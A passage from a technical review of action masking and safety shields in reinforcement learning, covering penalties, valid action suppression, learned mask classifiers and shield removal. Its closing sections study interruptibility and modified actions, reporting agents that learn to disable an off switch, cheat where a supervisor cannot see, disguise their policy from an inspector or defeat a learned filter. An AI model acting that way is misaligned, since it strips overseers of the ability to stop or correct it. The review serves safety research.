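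They compared this shield with ordinary PPO, Lagrangian PPO and CPO on tasks that included grid worlds, a data buffer and a version of Pac-Man. The shielded agent stayed within its risk limit throughout training on every task. It earned clearly more reward than Lagrangian PPO and CPO, which appeared to learn the limit but did not earn a good reward on every task.

Ordinary PPO learnt faster than the shielded agent in every environment. The gap was widest in a grid where the agent has to cross a lava field by a bridge or go around it. The best route if safety is ignored goes straight up, and PPO found it at once, while the shielded agent had to look for a longer one. Even a correct safety mask can therefore slow learning, because it may block the easiest source of reward. The mask in the harvesting task, by contrast, blocks only orders that achieve nothing.

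### Where a mask gains little

The advantage of a mask also shrinks when it removes few actions. In *When Robots Say No*, Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025) simulate a robot that receives orders, some of them dangerous. The robot can respond in seven ways: comply, refuse in one of four styles, ask for clarification or propose an alternative. The mask forbids only complying, and only when the risk is high, so even without a mask, a robot choosing at random would avoid the forbidden response six times out of seven.

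Kuzmenko and Shvai trained each agent for 600,000 steps with five seeds. They tested the agents first on the kinds of simulated user seen in training, then on unfamiliar kinds with added disturbances. The "harm" columns give the share of risky orders that the robot obeyed with harmful results. The last row shows an ordinary PPO agent without the separate penalty that normally keeps the user's trust within a chosen range.

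| Method | Harm, familiar users | Harm, unfamiliar users | Refusals per episode, familiar | Refusals per episode, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 1.7% | 9.9% | 14.2 | 27.9 |
| Lagrangian PPO | 1.5% | 8.9% | 16.9 | 30.1 |
| Masked PPO | 1.3% | 8.3% | 15.6 | 31.2 |
| Ordinary PPO, no trust penalty | 1.2% | 8.4% | 16.6 | 30.8 |

Kuzmenko and Shvai write in their abstract that masking eliminates unsafe compliance, but their results show only a reduction. The robot sees a noisy estimate of each order's risk, and if the mask relies on that estimate, it will let some dangerous orders through. The ordinary agent was also a strong baseline, since its reward penalized every harmful outcome and gave that penalty the largest weight of any term. Dropping the trust penalty made it about as safe as the masked agent, so the mask improved safety no more than one change to the reward did.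 The masked agent did keep more of the unfamiliar users' trust, at 0.58 against 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. These figures describe trained agents and don't measure how many harmful orders each one obeyed while learning.

In one driving experiment, masking slowed learning. In *Action Space Reduction Strategies for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving*, Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025) trained PPO in the CARLA simulator with 11 steering positions and two throttle settings. Their mask allowed only steering positions within two notches of the current one, which usually left 10 of the 22 actions. The masked agent took 2.75 million steps to reach 60 per cent of the best reward any agent achieved, compared with 1.88 million for the unmasked agent.

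After training, the masked agent completed every test drive on straight roads, while the unmasked agent completed half. On routes with one turn, the masked agent completed 25 per cent and the unmasked agent 75 per cent. Overall, each agent completed 35 of the 55 test drives.

Random exploration would pick an allowed action almost half the time here, and the reward gives feedback at every step on speed, lane position and progress. Exploring without a mask was therefore far less of a disadvantage than it would be in the harvesting task. Most of the masked actions were also merely abrupt, and an agent can learn from an abrupt turn.

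In the same study, redefining the actions helped considerably more than masking them. Another agent chose changes in steering, such as "0.1 further left", instead of absolute positions. At each step it could reach almost the same steering positions as the masked agent, but it needed only 1.02 million steps and completed 43 of the 55 drives. For this agent, the same output always meant the same change of direction, and it had only 10 actions to learn about.

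*Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (2025) reports a clearer failure, in which masking invalid actions made learning worse with every reinforcement learning algorithm tried. The task was to add geometric constraints to engineering drawings. The paper suggests that the mask may have restricted exploration too much, or that changing the mask over time may have complicated the decision problem. The second explanation is weak if the mask depends only on the state, because the gradient is then still correct. A mismatch between the probabilities used for sampling and those used for the update could also cause this result.

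### Violations during training

In *Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Dastani and Wang (2026) record both final reward and violations during training, on 16 puzzles with five seeds each. In one puzzle, the agent must place queens on a chessboard one at a time so that none attacks another. The designer supplies the rules, and a network learns to recognise the state of the board from labels that show only whether a move broke a rule. The program then masks every move that the rules forbid in the state the network predicts.

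The table gives the final reward for some of these puzzles and, in brackets, the share of training episodes with at least one broken rule. Visual Sudoku shows the board as images of handwritten digits.

| Puzzle | PPO | Lagrangian PPO | Learned mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku, 2×2 | 1.3 (14.9%) | 1.3 (0.7%) | 1.3 (0.1%) |
| Sudoku, 3×3 | −0.4 (99.6%) | −0.4 (99.9%) | 1.6 (0.3%) |
| Sudoku, 5×5 | −5.2 (100%) | −5.3 (100%) | 2.7 (4.3%) |
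| Four queens | 0.0 (99.8%) | 0.0 (100%) | 1.0 (2.3%) |
| Ten queens | −0.6 (100%) | −1.0 (100%) | 1.0 (1.5%) |
| Visual Sudoku, 2×2 | 1.2 (60.0%) | 1.1 (25.0%) | 1.2 (6.1%) |
| Visual Sudoku, 5×5 | −2.2 (100%) | −2.5 (100%) | 0.8 (2.5%) |

On the smallest Sudoku, PPO, Lagrangian PPO and the masked agent all finished with the same reward, but PPO broke a rule in about one in seven training episodes and the masked agent in one in a thousand. On larger boards, PPO and Lagrangian PPO failed to solve the puzzle at all. Lagrangian PPO broke a rule in at least 99.9 per cent of its episodes in 14 of the 16 puzzles.

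The odds are even worse than in the harvesting task, because one wrong move spoils the whole solution. An agent that puts each queen on a random square solves the four-queen puzzle about once in 1,400 attempts and the ten-queen puzzle about once in 38 billion. Increasing the penalty for breaking a rule doesn't help much if the agent has almost no legal solutions to learn from.

The masked agent also had more information. Lagrangian PPO received a cost of 1 for each forbidden move but was not given the rules. When Han and colleagues trained both agents on a single forbidden move, Lagrangian PPO made only that move less likely, while their method inferred from the rules that three related moves were also forbidden. Their results therefore measure the combined effect of masking and knowing the rules. The same is true of most comparisons between masks and penalties, because a mask has to come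 from knowledge that the penalised agent lacks.

Masks that reach the same final reward can also differ in how often they break rules during training. PLPG, a rival method in the same tests, uses a soft mask, which makes suspect actions less likely without ruling them out. On the eight-queen puzzle, PLPG and the learned mask both finished with a reward of 1.0, but PLPG broke a rule in 41.6 per cent of training episodes, compared with 1.1 per cent for the learned mask. The learned mask made most of its mistakes early in training, before the network could read the board reliably.

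In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026), by contrast, CPO and Lagrangian PPO often earned higher returns than a shielded agent but still had some chance of ending in an unsafe state. The shield had to learn a model of the system's dynamics, and it allowed some violations until that model was accurate and none afterward. The shielded agent used A2C, so part of the difference in return may come from the algorithm.

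Tomilin and colleagues, whose benchmark compares penalty-based methods, now score total violation over training separately from the final result. They also measure how early an agent earns a high reward, which ranks the methods differently than final reward does. A mask can look better or worse depending on which measure a study reports.

### Could better penalties close the gap?

A well-chosen penalty can probably match the return of a mask when many actions are valid. On the smallest harvesting map, the best penalty reached the same return as the mask but took about 1.7 times as long. Penalties ten and a hundred times larger did worse or failed completely, so a study that tried only −1 would have wrongly suggested that this map required masking.

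On the larger maps, none of the four penalties, which ranged from 0 to −1, came close to matching masking. An intermediate value is unlikely to help an agent that almost never finds a useful action by chance. More training, a different entropy bonus or small rewards for approaching a resource might help, but Huang and Ontañón tested none of these. Their result is strong evidence that masking saves training time when valid actions and rewards are both rare, but it doesn't show that an unmasked agent could never learn the task.

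There are fewer tests with tuned penalties for unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (2026), whose agents choose among *options* (short routines of several actions), makes a more careful comparison. It tries six penalties from −0.1 to −1 and keeps the one with the fewest violations on each of its two maps. For the Lagrangian agent, it varies both the cost limit and the step size of the multiplier, and considers only settings that let the agent solve the task. This last condition rules out agents that avoid violations but fail at the task. In the harvesting task, choosing the penalty by violations alone could have favoured −1 on the smallest map, where agents trained with that penalty gave no orders to invalid cells but harvested nothing.

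## What the network learns with a mask, and what happens when the mask is removed

A mask speeds up learning partly because the agent wastes fewer attempts. It also prevents what Zabounidis and colleagues call *valid action suppression*. Without a mask, an agent learns to avoid an action in states where it is useless, and the network's shared weights carry this avoidance over to states where the agent will need the action. A mask prevents this by blocking the gradient to a forbidden action's logit, but as a result the network isn't trained to recognize which actions are forbidden. An agent trained with a mask can therefore fail badly without one.

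### How an action becomes rare where it is needed

MiniHack, a collection of small dungeon games, has an "open door" action that works only next to a closed door. Suppose the network describes each cell by two numbers, or *features*. The first is always 1, and the second is 1 next to a door and 0 elsewhere, so a corridor cell away from any door has the features (1, 0) and a cell next to a door has (1, 1). The logit for "open door" is a weighted sum of the two features, and both weights start at zero.

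The agent begins in a corridor, where trying to open a door wastes a turn. Each update lowers the door-opening action's weight on the feature that is 1 everywhere. When that weight reaches −3, the action's logit is −3 both in the corridor and beside the door, where the agent has never been. If the other ten actions gain equally, the probability of opening the door falls from 1/11 (about 0.091) to 0.0037. A positive weight on the door feature would correct this, but that weight stays at zero until the agent reaches a door.

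The theorem covers the general case. It assumes fixed features $\phi(s)$, a separate set of weights $w_a$ for each of $n$ actions, and equal logits at the start. Action $a$ is invalid in every state visited so far but valid in an unvisited state $s^*$. Two conditions must hold:

- *Payoff:* in every visited state, the invalid action has a lower expected return than some valid action.
- *Overlap:* the features of $s^*$ resemble those of the visited states closely enough that lowering the action's logit in the visited states also lowers it in $s^*$.

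On average, the policy gradient changes an action's logit in proportion to its probability times its advantage. If the invalid action has a negative advantage, a gradient step of size $\eta$ lowers its logit in the unvisited state by

$$\kappa_t = \eta\, \phi(s^*) \cdot \mathbb{E}_s\left[\pi_t(a \mid s)\, |A_t(s,a)|\, \phi(s)\right]$$

The overlap condition requires this number to be positive. Adding it up over all the steps so far gives $K$, the total fall in the action's logit in a state that the agent has never seen. The changes to the $n$ logits always sum to zero, so the other logits rise on average and the denominator of the softmax cannot fall below its starting value. It follows that

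$$\pi(a \mid s^*) \le \frac{e^{-K}}{n}$$

In the door example, $K$ is 3 and $n$ is 11, so the bound is 0.0045, slightly above the true value of 0.0037. A penalty for invalid actions would worsen suppression because it increases the size of the advantage, which makes $K$ grow faster.

The payoff condition is too weak to support the argument, because it compares the invalid action with the best valid one, while the policy gradient compares it with the policy's average return. Suppose three actions are equally likely: walking on returns 1, trying to open a door that isn't there returns 0, and attacking a much stronger monster returns −4. The average is −1, so trying the door has an advantage of +1 and PPO makes it more common. PPO suppresses the invalid action only when it is worse than average, which becomes more likely as the policy improves.

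Zabounidis and colleagues describe the decay as exponential in the number of gradient steps, but that is true only while $\kappa$ stays roughly constant. As with a penalty, the updates shrink as the action becomes rare in the visited states. In the corridor, with a fixed advantage of −1 and a step size of 1, $K$ rises by 0.09 on the first step but by only 0.001 once the action's probability has fallen to 0.001.

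An entropy bonus helps only partly. In visited states it keeps some probability on the invalid action, which limits how far the shared weights fall, but the agent keeps wasting turns on that action. The bonus gives no direct update in states the agent hasn't reached. By the time the agent reaches one, the action's probability is already very small, and the bonus has little effect because its gradient is multiplied by that probability. At a probability of 0.0001 and a bonus weight of 0.01, an average update with step size 1 raises the logit by less than 0.00001.

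The bonus outweighs even the largest possible advantage once an action's probability is low enough, but that threshold is too low to offer practical protection. With rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.99 and the same bonus weight, it is about $e^{-10{,}000}$.

### Suppression in Craftax and MiniHack

Zabounidis and colleagues trained PPO agents on three games. Craftax is a survival game with 43 actions, and Craftax-Classic is a smaller version with 17. In the MiniHack task, the agent has 11 actions and moves through five rooms joined by corridors. They used three kinds of network: a simple one without memory, a recurrent one, and a hybrid of two newer designs for processing sequences. They ran four seeds per setting, for a billion steps in the Craftax games and 200 million in MiniHack.

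In Craftax, "descend" works only on a ladder leading down, and only after the agent has killed eight monsters on that floor. Without a mask, the probability of "descend" in states where it was valid fell from 1/43, about 0.023, to below 0.0001 within 50 million steps. This drop by a factor of about 230 corresponds to a $K$ of about 5.4 if the bound is tight. In MiniHack, the probability of "open door" fell from 0.09 to below 0.001. The masked agents kept the probabilities of both actions at roughly 0.5 or higher.

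Early in training, the unmasked Craftax agents chose a valid action on fewer than 15 per cent of steps. This is about the rate expected from random choice, since only five to eight of the 43 actions are usually valid. Craftax did not penalise invalid actions, so the wasted turn alone was enough to cause suppression.

The damage was mostly temporary. The probability of "descend" stayed below 0.01 for more than 100 million steps, over a tenth of the training run, and recovered once the agent was reaching ladders often enough to relearn the action's value. With the hybrid network, the masked agent finished training on Craftax with a return of 45.6, compared with 43.9 for the unmasked agent. In Craftax-Classic, the unmasked agent scored higher, with 19.2 to the masked agent's 18.9. The gap in Craftax was larger with the simple network, where the masked agent reached 30.4 and the unmasked agent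 26.9.

In MiniHack, nearly every agent ended close to the perfect score of 1.0, but the unmasked agents took longer to reach that level. The hybrid network needed 63 per cent of its training with a mask and 84 per cent without. For the recurrent network, the figures were 16 and 29 per cent. Suppression can't explain all of the delay, because the unmasked agents also lost turns to invalid actions throughout.

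A small difference in return can matter more than it seems to. In Craftax-Classic, where the maximum is about 21, agents that scored 20.5 collected diamonds in about 60 per cent of episodes, and agents that scored 19.8 did so in about 20 per cent. (The higher score came from an agent that had both a mask and additional training to predict it.)

The theorem assumes fixed features, but a deep network learns its features. Zabounidis and colleagues therefore also measured the correlation between the network's internal activations in states where an action was valid and in states where it was invalid. With a mask, the correlation stayed between about 0.8 and 1.0. Without one, it fell to about 0.3 for "descend". They attribute this drop to the collapse of the action's probability, not to the network being trained to recognize when the action is valid. Correlation isn't quite the quantity in the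 theorem's overlap condition, but the high values make it plausible that updates spread as the theorem describes.

### When the forbidden action pays

Some unsafe actions earn more than any safe one, so the payoff condition fails for them. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) describes a simulated walking robot whose actions must stay within a power limit. The environment normally resets when the robot exceeds the limit. With the reset removed, ordinary PPO learned a policy with an average return of about 2,178, slightly more than the masked agent's, though returns varied so widely between test runs that the difference may be luck. Only 0.05 per cent of the unmasked agent's actions were within the limit.

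The drone task in *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) has the same conflict. The simulated drone earns reward for following a figure-eight path, but the permitted area is 5 per cent smaller than the path, so perfect tracking violates the constraints. PPO trained with neither a safeguard nor a penalty violated them on 83 per cent of its training steps. Its finished policy earned 222 out of a possible 250 when flying freely, and 200 when a shield kept it within the limits.

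In cases like these, shared weights also raise the unsafe action's probability in similar states that the agent has not yet reached.

When unsafe actions reduce return, generalising the network's avoidance of them to other states is useful, and designers who use penalties rely on it. Valid action suppression is the same generalisation applied to states where the action would have been right, so whether generalising helps depends on whether the network's features separate those states from the ones where the action is unsafe.

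### What a masked network does without its mask

Training under a mask doesn't determine what the network would do without it. Suppose "up" leads the island robot into the water, and two networks both give "left" a logit of 2 and "right" and "down" logits of 0, but the first gives "up" −5 and the second gives it 9. With "up" masked, both networks go left with a probability of 0.79 and right or down with 0.11 each, so the reward can't distinguish between them. Without the mask, the first network steps into the water about once in 1,400 choices, and the second does so almost every time.

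Chance and shared weights determine how much probability the network gives to invalid actions without the mask, and the shared weights tend to raise it. A masked Craftax agent learns to descend when it stands on a ladder, and those updates also raise the logit for "descend" in similar states. No update lowers that logit in states where the mask forbids descending. Early in training, the hybrid network gave "descend" a probability of about 0.3 to 0.5 in states where the action was invalid, and only the mask kept the agent from trying it.

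Without the true mask, all three kinds of masked agent earned a return of −0.9 in Craftax. The game deducts 0.1 for each point of health lost, so an agent that loses nine points of health and achieves nothing gets −0.9. In MiniHack, where the masked agents had been nearly perfect, the return fell to between 0.1 and 0.3.

These scores come from tests that replaced the true mask with a predicted one. The appendix attributes the collapse to the masked agent's lack of a classification head, the part of the network that predicts the mask, so the agent had no trained replacement for its mask. If an untrained head supplied the mask instead, it would have blocked useful actions as well as allowing invalid ones, and the test would exaggerate how much performance drops when the mask is simply switched off. The nearly identical scores across networks and seeds also look more like the result of blocked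 actions than of a mixture of good and bad choices. When Huang and Ontañón removed the mask without replacing it, their agents kept between 43 and 84 per cent of their return.

### Predicting the mask

Zabounidis and colleagues propose *feasibility classification* for cases where the true mask is available during training but not afterwards. A simulator can often provide the mask easily, while a physical robot may have no direct way to get it. For each action, they add a small classifier that uses the network's features to estimate whether the action is valid in the current state. They train the classifiers on the same labels that supply the mask. After training, the program allows each action whose classifier gives it a score above 0.5.

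The total loss is PPO's loss plus 10 times the classification loss. Gradients from the classification loss also reach the layers that the classifiers share with the policy, which gives those layers the signal that masking removes. The policy's logits come from a separate output, so a classifier can learn that "descend" is invalid in most states without directly making the policy less likely to choose it.

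Most actions are invalid in most states, so a classifier that always predicted "invalid" would be right more than 80 per cent of the time in Craftax. A *focal loss* counters this by giving easy cases less weight. It multiplies each error term by $(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the probability the classifier gave to the correct answer. This factor is 0.01 when $p = 0.9$ and 0.25 when $p = 0.5$.

The *KL-balanced loss* also takes account of how much an error would change the agent's behaviour. It weights each action by

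$$w_a(s) = \pi(a \mid s)\,\left|\log \pi_{\text{true}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{pred}}(a \mid s)\right|$$

where $\pi_{\text{true}}$ is the policy under the true mask and $\pi_{\text{pred}}$ is the policy under the predicted one. The weights in each state are then rescaled to sum to one. (For this calculation, a forbidden action gets a logit of −20 instead of negative infinity, which keeps the logarithms finite.) Suppose the classifiers wrongly forbid two actions in the same state, one that the policy chooses 90 per cent of the time and one that it chooses 1 per cent of the time. The error on the common action then gets more than 100 times the weight of the other.

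The table shows the final returns in Craftax. The classifiers in the last two rows used the KL-balanced loss.

| Training and test | Simple network | Recurrent network | Hybrid network |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | 26.9 | 36.7 | 43.9 |
| Mask, tested with true mask | 30.4 | 38.3 | 45.6 |
| Mask, tested with predicted mask | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Mask and classifiers, tested with true mask | 28.7 | 38.1 | 48.8 |
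| Mask and classifiers, tested with predicted mask | 28.6 | 36.4 | 43.2 |

The classifiers improved the masked agents' performance, but with the recurrent and hybrid networks, only to about the level of an agent trained without a mask. The choice of loss strongly affected the results. With focal loss alone, the hybrid network scored 21.2 under its predicted mask.

Zabounidis and colleagues also report that classification improves on masking alone when the true mask is available, but the evidence in Craftax is uneven. The hybrid network gained 7 per cent, the recurrent network's return hardly changed, and the simple network's average fell, with large differences between seeds.

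An additional experiment trained the classifiers without using the mask to choose actions. They reached the same 99 per cent accuracy, and the resulting agent did as well under predicted masks as one trained with the true mask. Masking during training therefore did not improve the classifiers. The reason to use it is to avoid the long period of suppression and, for unsafe actions, the accidents.

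At 99 per cent accuracy, a safety mask that makes 43 predictions in every state still has one wrong entry in every two or three states, if the errors are evenly spread. The KL-balanced weights also reflect how likely the policy is to choose an action, not how much harm the action would do, so a dangerous action that the policy rarely favours has little influence on what the classifiers learn.

### Training the policy to do without

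The alternative is to teach the policy to avoid the actions the safeguard would block. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) trains an agent to assign jobs to machines in a simulated factory, and adds a term to PPO's loss that lowers the logits of invalid actions. The mask already identifies the invalid actions, so the agent can learn to avoid them without trying them. According to the paper, the policy should rely less on an external mask over time.

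This approach brings back the risk of suppression. The added loss lowers an action's logit in states where the action is invalid, and because the weights are shared, it can also lower the logit in states where the action is needed. Keeping the mask on during training would not fully prevent this. If "descend" has a much lower logit than the other moves allowed on the ladder, the policy will still rarely choose it, even after the mask removes the invalid actions.

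Most of the other removal tests use shields that correct continuous actions after the policy chooses them. A policy under a shield can also get a good return while proposing actions that would be dangerous if left uncorrected.

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) trained PPO to steer a simulated agent around obstacles to a goal. Their shield caps the agent's speed toward an obstacle in proportion to the remaining distance, and replaces any velocity that exceeds the cap with the nearest permitted one. They also added a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, and tested the trained policies in 1,000 random layouts.

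| Training | Success with shield | Success without shield |
|---|---|---|
| Neither shield nor correction penalty | – | 51.4% |
| Shield only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Correction penalty only | – | 91.9% |
| Shield and correction penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |

Once the shield was removed, the agent trained with only a shield did worse than an agent that had never had one. The reward deducted a point for every collision, but the shield had prevented collisions during training, so the policy had probably never learned to go around obstacles by itself.

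Adding the penalty made the policy far less dependent on the shield. Most of that improvement came from the penalty, since the agent trained with the penalty alone did almost as well, and a gap of 0.8 percentage points in 1,000 tests could easily be chance. The shield mainly sped up learning and reduced collisions during training. It may also have made the policy more robust. With random disturbances to the agent's motion in both training and tests, the agent trained with the shield and the penalty succeeded in 91.7 per cent of layouts, compared with 87.6 per cent for the agent trained with the penalty alone.

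Yang and colleagues also trained a humanoid robot with the combined method and ran it without a shield. It walked around obstacles even when following its commands would have caused a collision, and it climbed stairs 30 centimetres high, which a policy trained without the method could not do. Its success rate in simulation was 92.7 per cent, though, so about one run in 14 failed. *HULK* (2026), which trains humanoids for tasks that require physical force, likewise removes the shield and the penalty after training. The paper states that the shield's theoretical guarantee doesn't extend to the policy running without it.

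How well a policy works without its shield can depend strongly on the size of the penalty. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested four penalty weights in the figure-eight task, with five seeds each. Their shield simulates the drone's future path and changes a proposed action as little as possible while ensuring that a safe path remains available.

| Weight of correction penalty | Return with shield | Return without shield |
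|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With the shield on, all four policies look similar, and a developer tuning the weight would choose a weight of 1. That policy loses most of its return when the shield is removed. With a weight of 10, the return is less than 2 per cent below the best, and the drone keeps its average performance without a shield. But return only measures how closely the drone follows the path. None of the policies broke the constraints in tests with the shield on, but all four did without it, though less often with larger weights.

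*Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) found that agents come to depend on a shield in some tasks but not others. It trained agents with ten random seeds per setting and tested each finished policy with the shield on and off. PPO agents that balanced a pendulum scored the same either way. In a task where one spacecraft docks with another under a speed limit, the success rate was 92 per cent with the shield and 34 per cent without.

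The rewards probably explain part of the difference. Keeping the pendulum upright is both the task and the safety rule, so an agent that learns the task also learns the rule. In docking, the agent earns reward for closing the distance, while the shield controls its speed. Dependence on the shield also varied with the random seed and was more common with PPO than with SAC. Agents penalized whenever the shield intervened were less likely to become dependent.

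The same study found that the most effective approach was to train without a shield and penalise violations. Agents trained this way learned behaviour that worked with or without a shield, but they had to break the safety rules during training to learn it. Where such violations are unacceptable, the study recommends training with a shield and penalising the agent whenever the shield intervenes.

### Keeping the safeguard

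Developers often treat a mask or shield as a temporary training aid. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) says that the shield may be discarded once the agent has learned an optimal policy, or kept to monitor the agent in operation. It describes monitoring as particularly useful when the optimal policy has no safety guarantee of its own.

A policy that is optimal under a shield can still propose unsafe actions, so it may be unsafe once the shield is removed. Removing the shield is defensible if the reward itself makes every unsafe action worse than a safe alternative and training has covered the states the agent will meet. PPO guarantees neither condition, so a developer who needs a guarantee has to keep the shield.

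A machine that keeps its shield after training must run the check at every step, with whatever information its sensors provide. Yang and colleagues chose to train humanoids for use without a shield partly because noisy estimates of the robot's state make such checks difficult on real hardware. In the drone simulation, the shield and related changes made each training step about five times slower, though the agent needed fewer steps to learn.

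A developer who plans to keep the safeguard should also train with it. Oh and colleagues, in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, recommend using the same shield in training and operation. They note that a policy trained without its shield may repeatedly attempt unsafe actions. On a drone this can cause *chattering*, in which the policy repeatedly tries to exceed a limit, the shield corrects it each time, and the motion becomes jerky.

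Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues compared policies trained with and without a shield on a real quadrotor, which flew a figure-eight with the shield on. The policy trained in simulation with neither a shield nor a penalty for breaking the constraints averaged a return of 264 out of 375. Policies trained with the shield averaged up to 316 and flew more smoothly. A policy trained with only the penalty achieved most of that gain, averaging 312, but it broke the constraints on 14 per cent of its training steps, compared with 6 per cent for the best shielded policy.

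## Does a masked agent learn to avoid the mask?

Masked PPO maximises the agent's return under the mask, so the agent should favour routes where the mask blocks fewer valuable actions. Designers often want this. For example, a masked car might keep its distance from the car ahead because the mask would forbid accelerating if it got too close. This is a problem when the agent can loosen the mask without reducing the danger, for instance by switching off a camera that the safety check relies on.

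### Interruptions as part of the task

In *Safely Interruptible Agents*, Orseau and Armstrong (2016) asked whether a robot would learn to avoid being stopped by a human operator. Their example robot can sort boxes inside a warehouse or earn a higher reward by carrying boxes in from outside. When it rains, which is half the time, the operator shuts the robot down and carries it indoors. This lowers the reward for going outside and gives the robot more reason to stay inside. They call an algorithm *safely interruptible* if the agent still learns to act as though nobody would interrupt it again.

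A two-state example shows how an agent can earn more by avoiding interruptions. In the first state, the agent can earn 0.9 and stay, or earn 1 and move to the second state. There it can keep earning 1 unless an interruption forces it to take an action that earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5 and no interruptions, moving on is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time, moving on is worth less than 1.75, so the agent earns most by never entering the second state. A forced action is equivalent to a mask that allows only one action, so the same arithmetic applies to masks.

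Whether a masked agent learns to avoid the mask depends on the algorithm. Q-learning computes values as if the agent will take the best action in the next state, even if an operator might prevent it. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible. Sarsa, a similar algorithm, uses the action that the agent takes next, so interruptions lower the value of the states where they happen. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether policy-search methods, the family that includes PPO, can easily be made safely interruptible.

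### When the executed action is not the chosen one

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, extend the analysis beyond interruptions. To the usual states, actions, transitions and rewards they add a function $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, the probability that the agent executes action $a$ in state $s$ when its policy is $\pi$. They call the result a *modified-action Markov decision process*. A mask is a simple case:

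$$P_A(a \mid \pi, s) = \begin{cases} \pi(a \mid s)/Z(s) & \text{if } a \text{ is allowed in } s \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$Z(s)$ is again the total probability of the allowed actions, so this is the masked policy that PPO samples from. The function can also describe a supervisor who inspects the network before letting the agent act.

Langlois and Everitt distinguish two ways a policy could earn more reward by getting around such modifications. With an *adversarial state incentive*, training favours policies that reach states where the modification restricts them less, perhaps by hiding from a supervisor or disabling an off switch. With an *adversarial policy incentive*, training favours policies that avoid the modification in the current state, perhaps by making the network look harmless to an inspector. Neither term implies that the agent intends anything.

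The training objective determines which incentives arise. *Evolution strategies* try out many slightly altered policies and move towards those with the highest total return. Since the return reflects every modification, both incentives are present. Q-learning has neither, because it updates its estimates towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

and $P_A$ does not appear in this target. Sarsa replaces the maximum with the value of one next action, which the program can choose in two ways. *Virtual Sarsa* draws it from the unmodified policy and has neither incentive. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the agent executes, so it accounts for modifications in later states but not in the current one. It has only the state incentive.

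A small test separates the two incentives. The agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real, and cheating earns one point more than honest work in either setting. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy cheats there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, for a reward of −3. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa chose the real task, cheated in both settings and usually had to abort. Agents trained with Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where they could cheat without oversight. Agents trained with evolution strategies worked honestly in simulation and cheated on the real task. Langlois and Everitt suggest that the low-scoring agents may be preferable, because their failures expose the flaw in the reward.

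### The off switch and the whisky

They also used two of the gridworlds that Leike and colleagues designed. In the first, the agent must pass through a cell where it has a 50 per cent chance of an interruption that holds it in place until the episode ends. A button on a longer path disables the interruption. An interrupted episode runs for 100 steps and returns −100, while reaching the goal returns 50 minus the number of steps. A short detour to the button therefore raises the expected return, but the designer wants the agent to leave the button alone.

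In the second, a flask of whisky worth 5 points is on the way to a goal worth 50. After drinking the whisky, the agent acts at random 90 per cent of the time and struggles to reach the goal. The designer wants the agent to anticipate this change to its future actions. Langlois and Everitt shrank this grid and biased the random moves away from the goal to make learning easier.

| Algorithm | Next action used in the update | Disabled the off switch? | Drank the whisky? |
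|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Best action, ignoring modifications | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | Drawn from the unmodified policy | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Action the agent executes | Yes | No |
| Evolution strategies | None; uses the total return | Yes | No |

Each algorithm did what the designer wanted in one task and failed in the other, because it either accounted for modifications in both or ignored them in both. This could change depending on whether the program records the proposed or the executed action. If it recorded the proposed action in the whisky task, the random moves would become part of the environment and Q-learning would learn to avoid the flask.

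Leike and colleagues attributed the difference to whether an algorithm learns from its own policy's data, as Sarsa does, or can learn from another policy's data, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa contradicts this explanation because it learns from its own policy's data yet behaves like Q-learning. The difference instead depends on which next action the update assumes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises training a shielded agent's critic on the executed action, but doing so doesn't by itself determine whether the agent will anticipate later restrictions.

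### Where masked PPO fits

Langlois and Everitt did not test PPO, so its place in this scheme is inferred from how it trains. Masked PPO follows the gradient of the masked policy's expected return, which is also the objective of evolution strategies. Its critic learns from returns collected under the mask, so if the mask blocks high-return actions in some state, the critic gives that state a lower value, and steps leading there get a lower advantage. Masked PPO should therefore learn to disable an off switch when doing so increases its expected return, and to avoid the whisky.

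The closest direct evidence comes from A2C, which has the same kind of critic as PPO. In the original off-switch task, Leike and colleagues found that A2C learned to press the button. Rainbow, which builds on Q-learning, did not learn to press it, as long as the program recorded the executed action.

If the mask depends only on the state, an agent trained with PPO gains nothing by disguising its policy. Changing the network's logits cannot add an action to the allowed set, and the network can already give the allowed actions whatever probabilities earn the most reward. The agent may still have an incentive to seek or avoid certain states because of what the mask allows there. If the filter is itself a trained network, the agent may also learn to defeat it. Langlois and Everitt report that this happened in *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017).

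Their result for REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, probably doesn't contradict this account of PPO. They tested it on three actions with rewards of 1, 0 and −1, where the modification mostly executed actions to which the policy gave a low probability. The best policy therefore gives the worst action the highest probability. Evolution strategies found this policy and averaged 0.55, while REINFORCE averaged −0.54. A gradient computed from the modified probabilities would have pointed towards the better policy, so REINFORCE probably used the unmodified ones, as naive masking does, whereas correctly masked PPO uses the modified ones.

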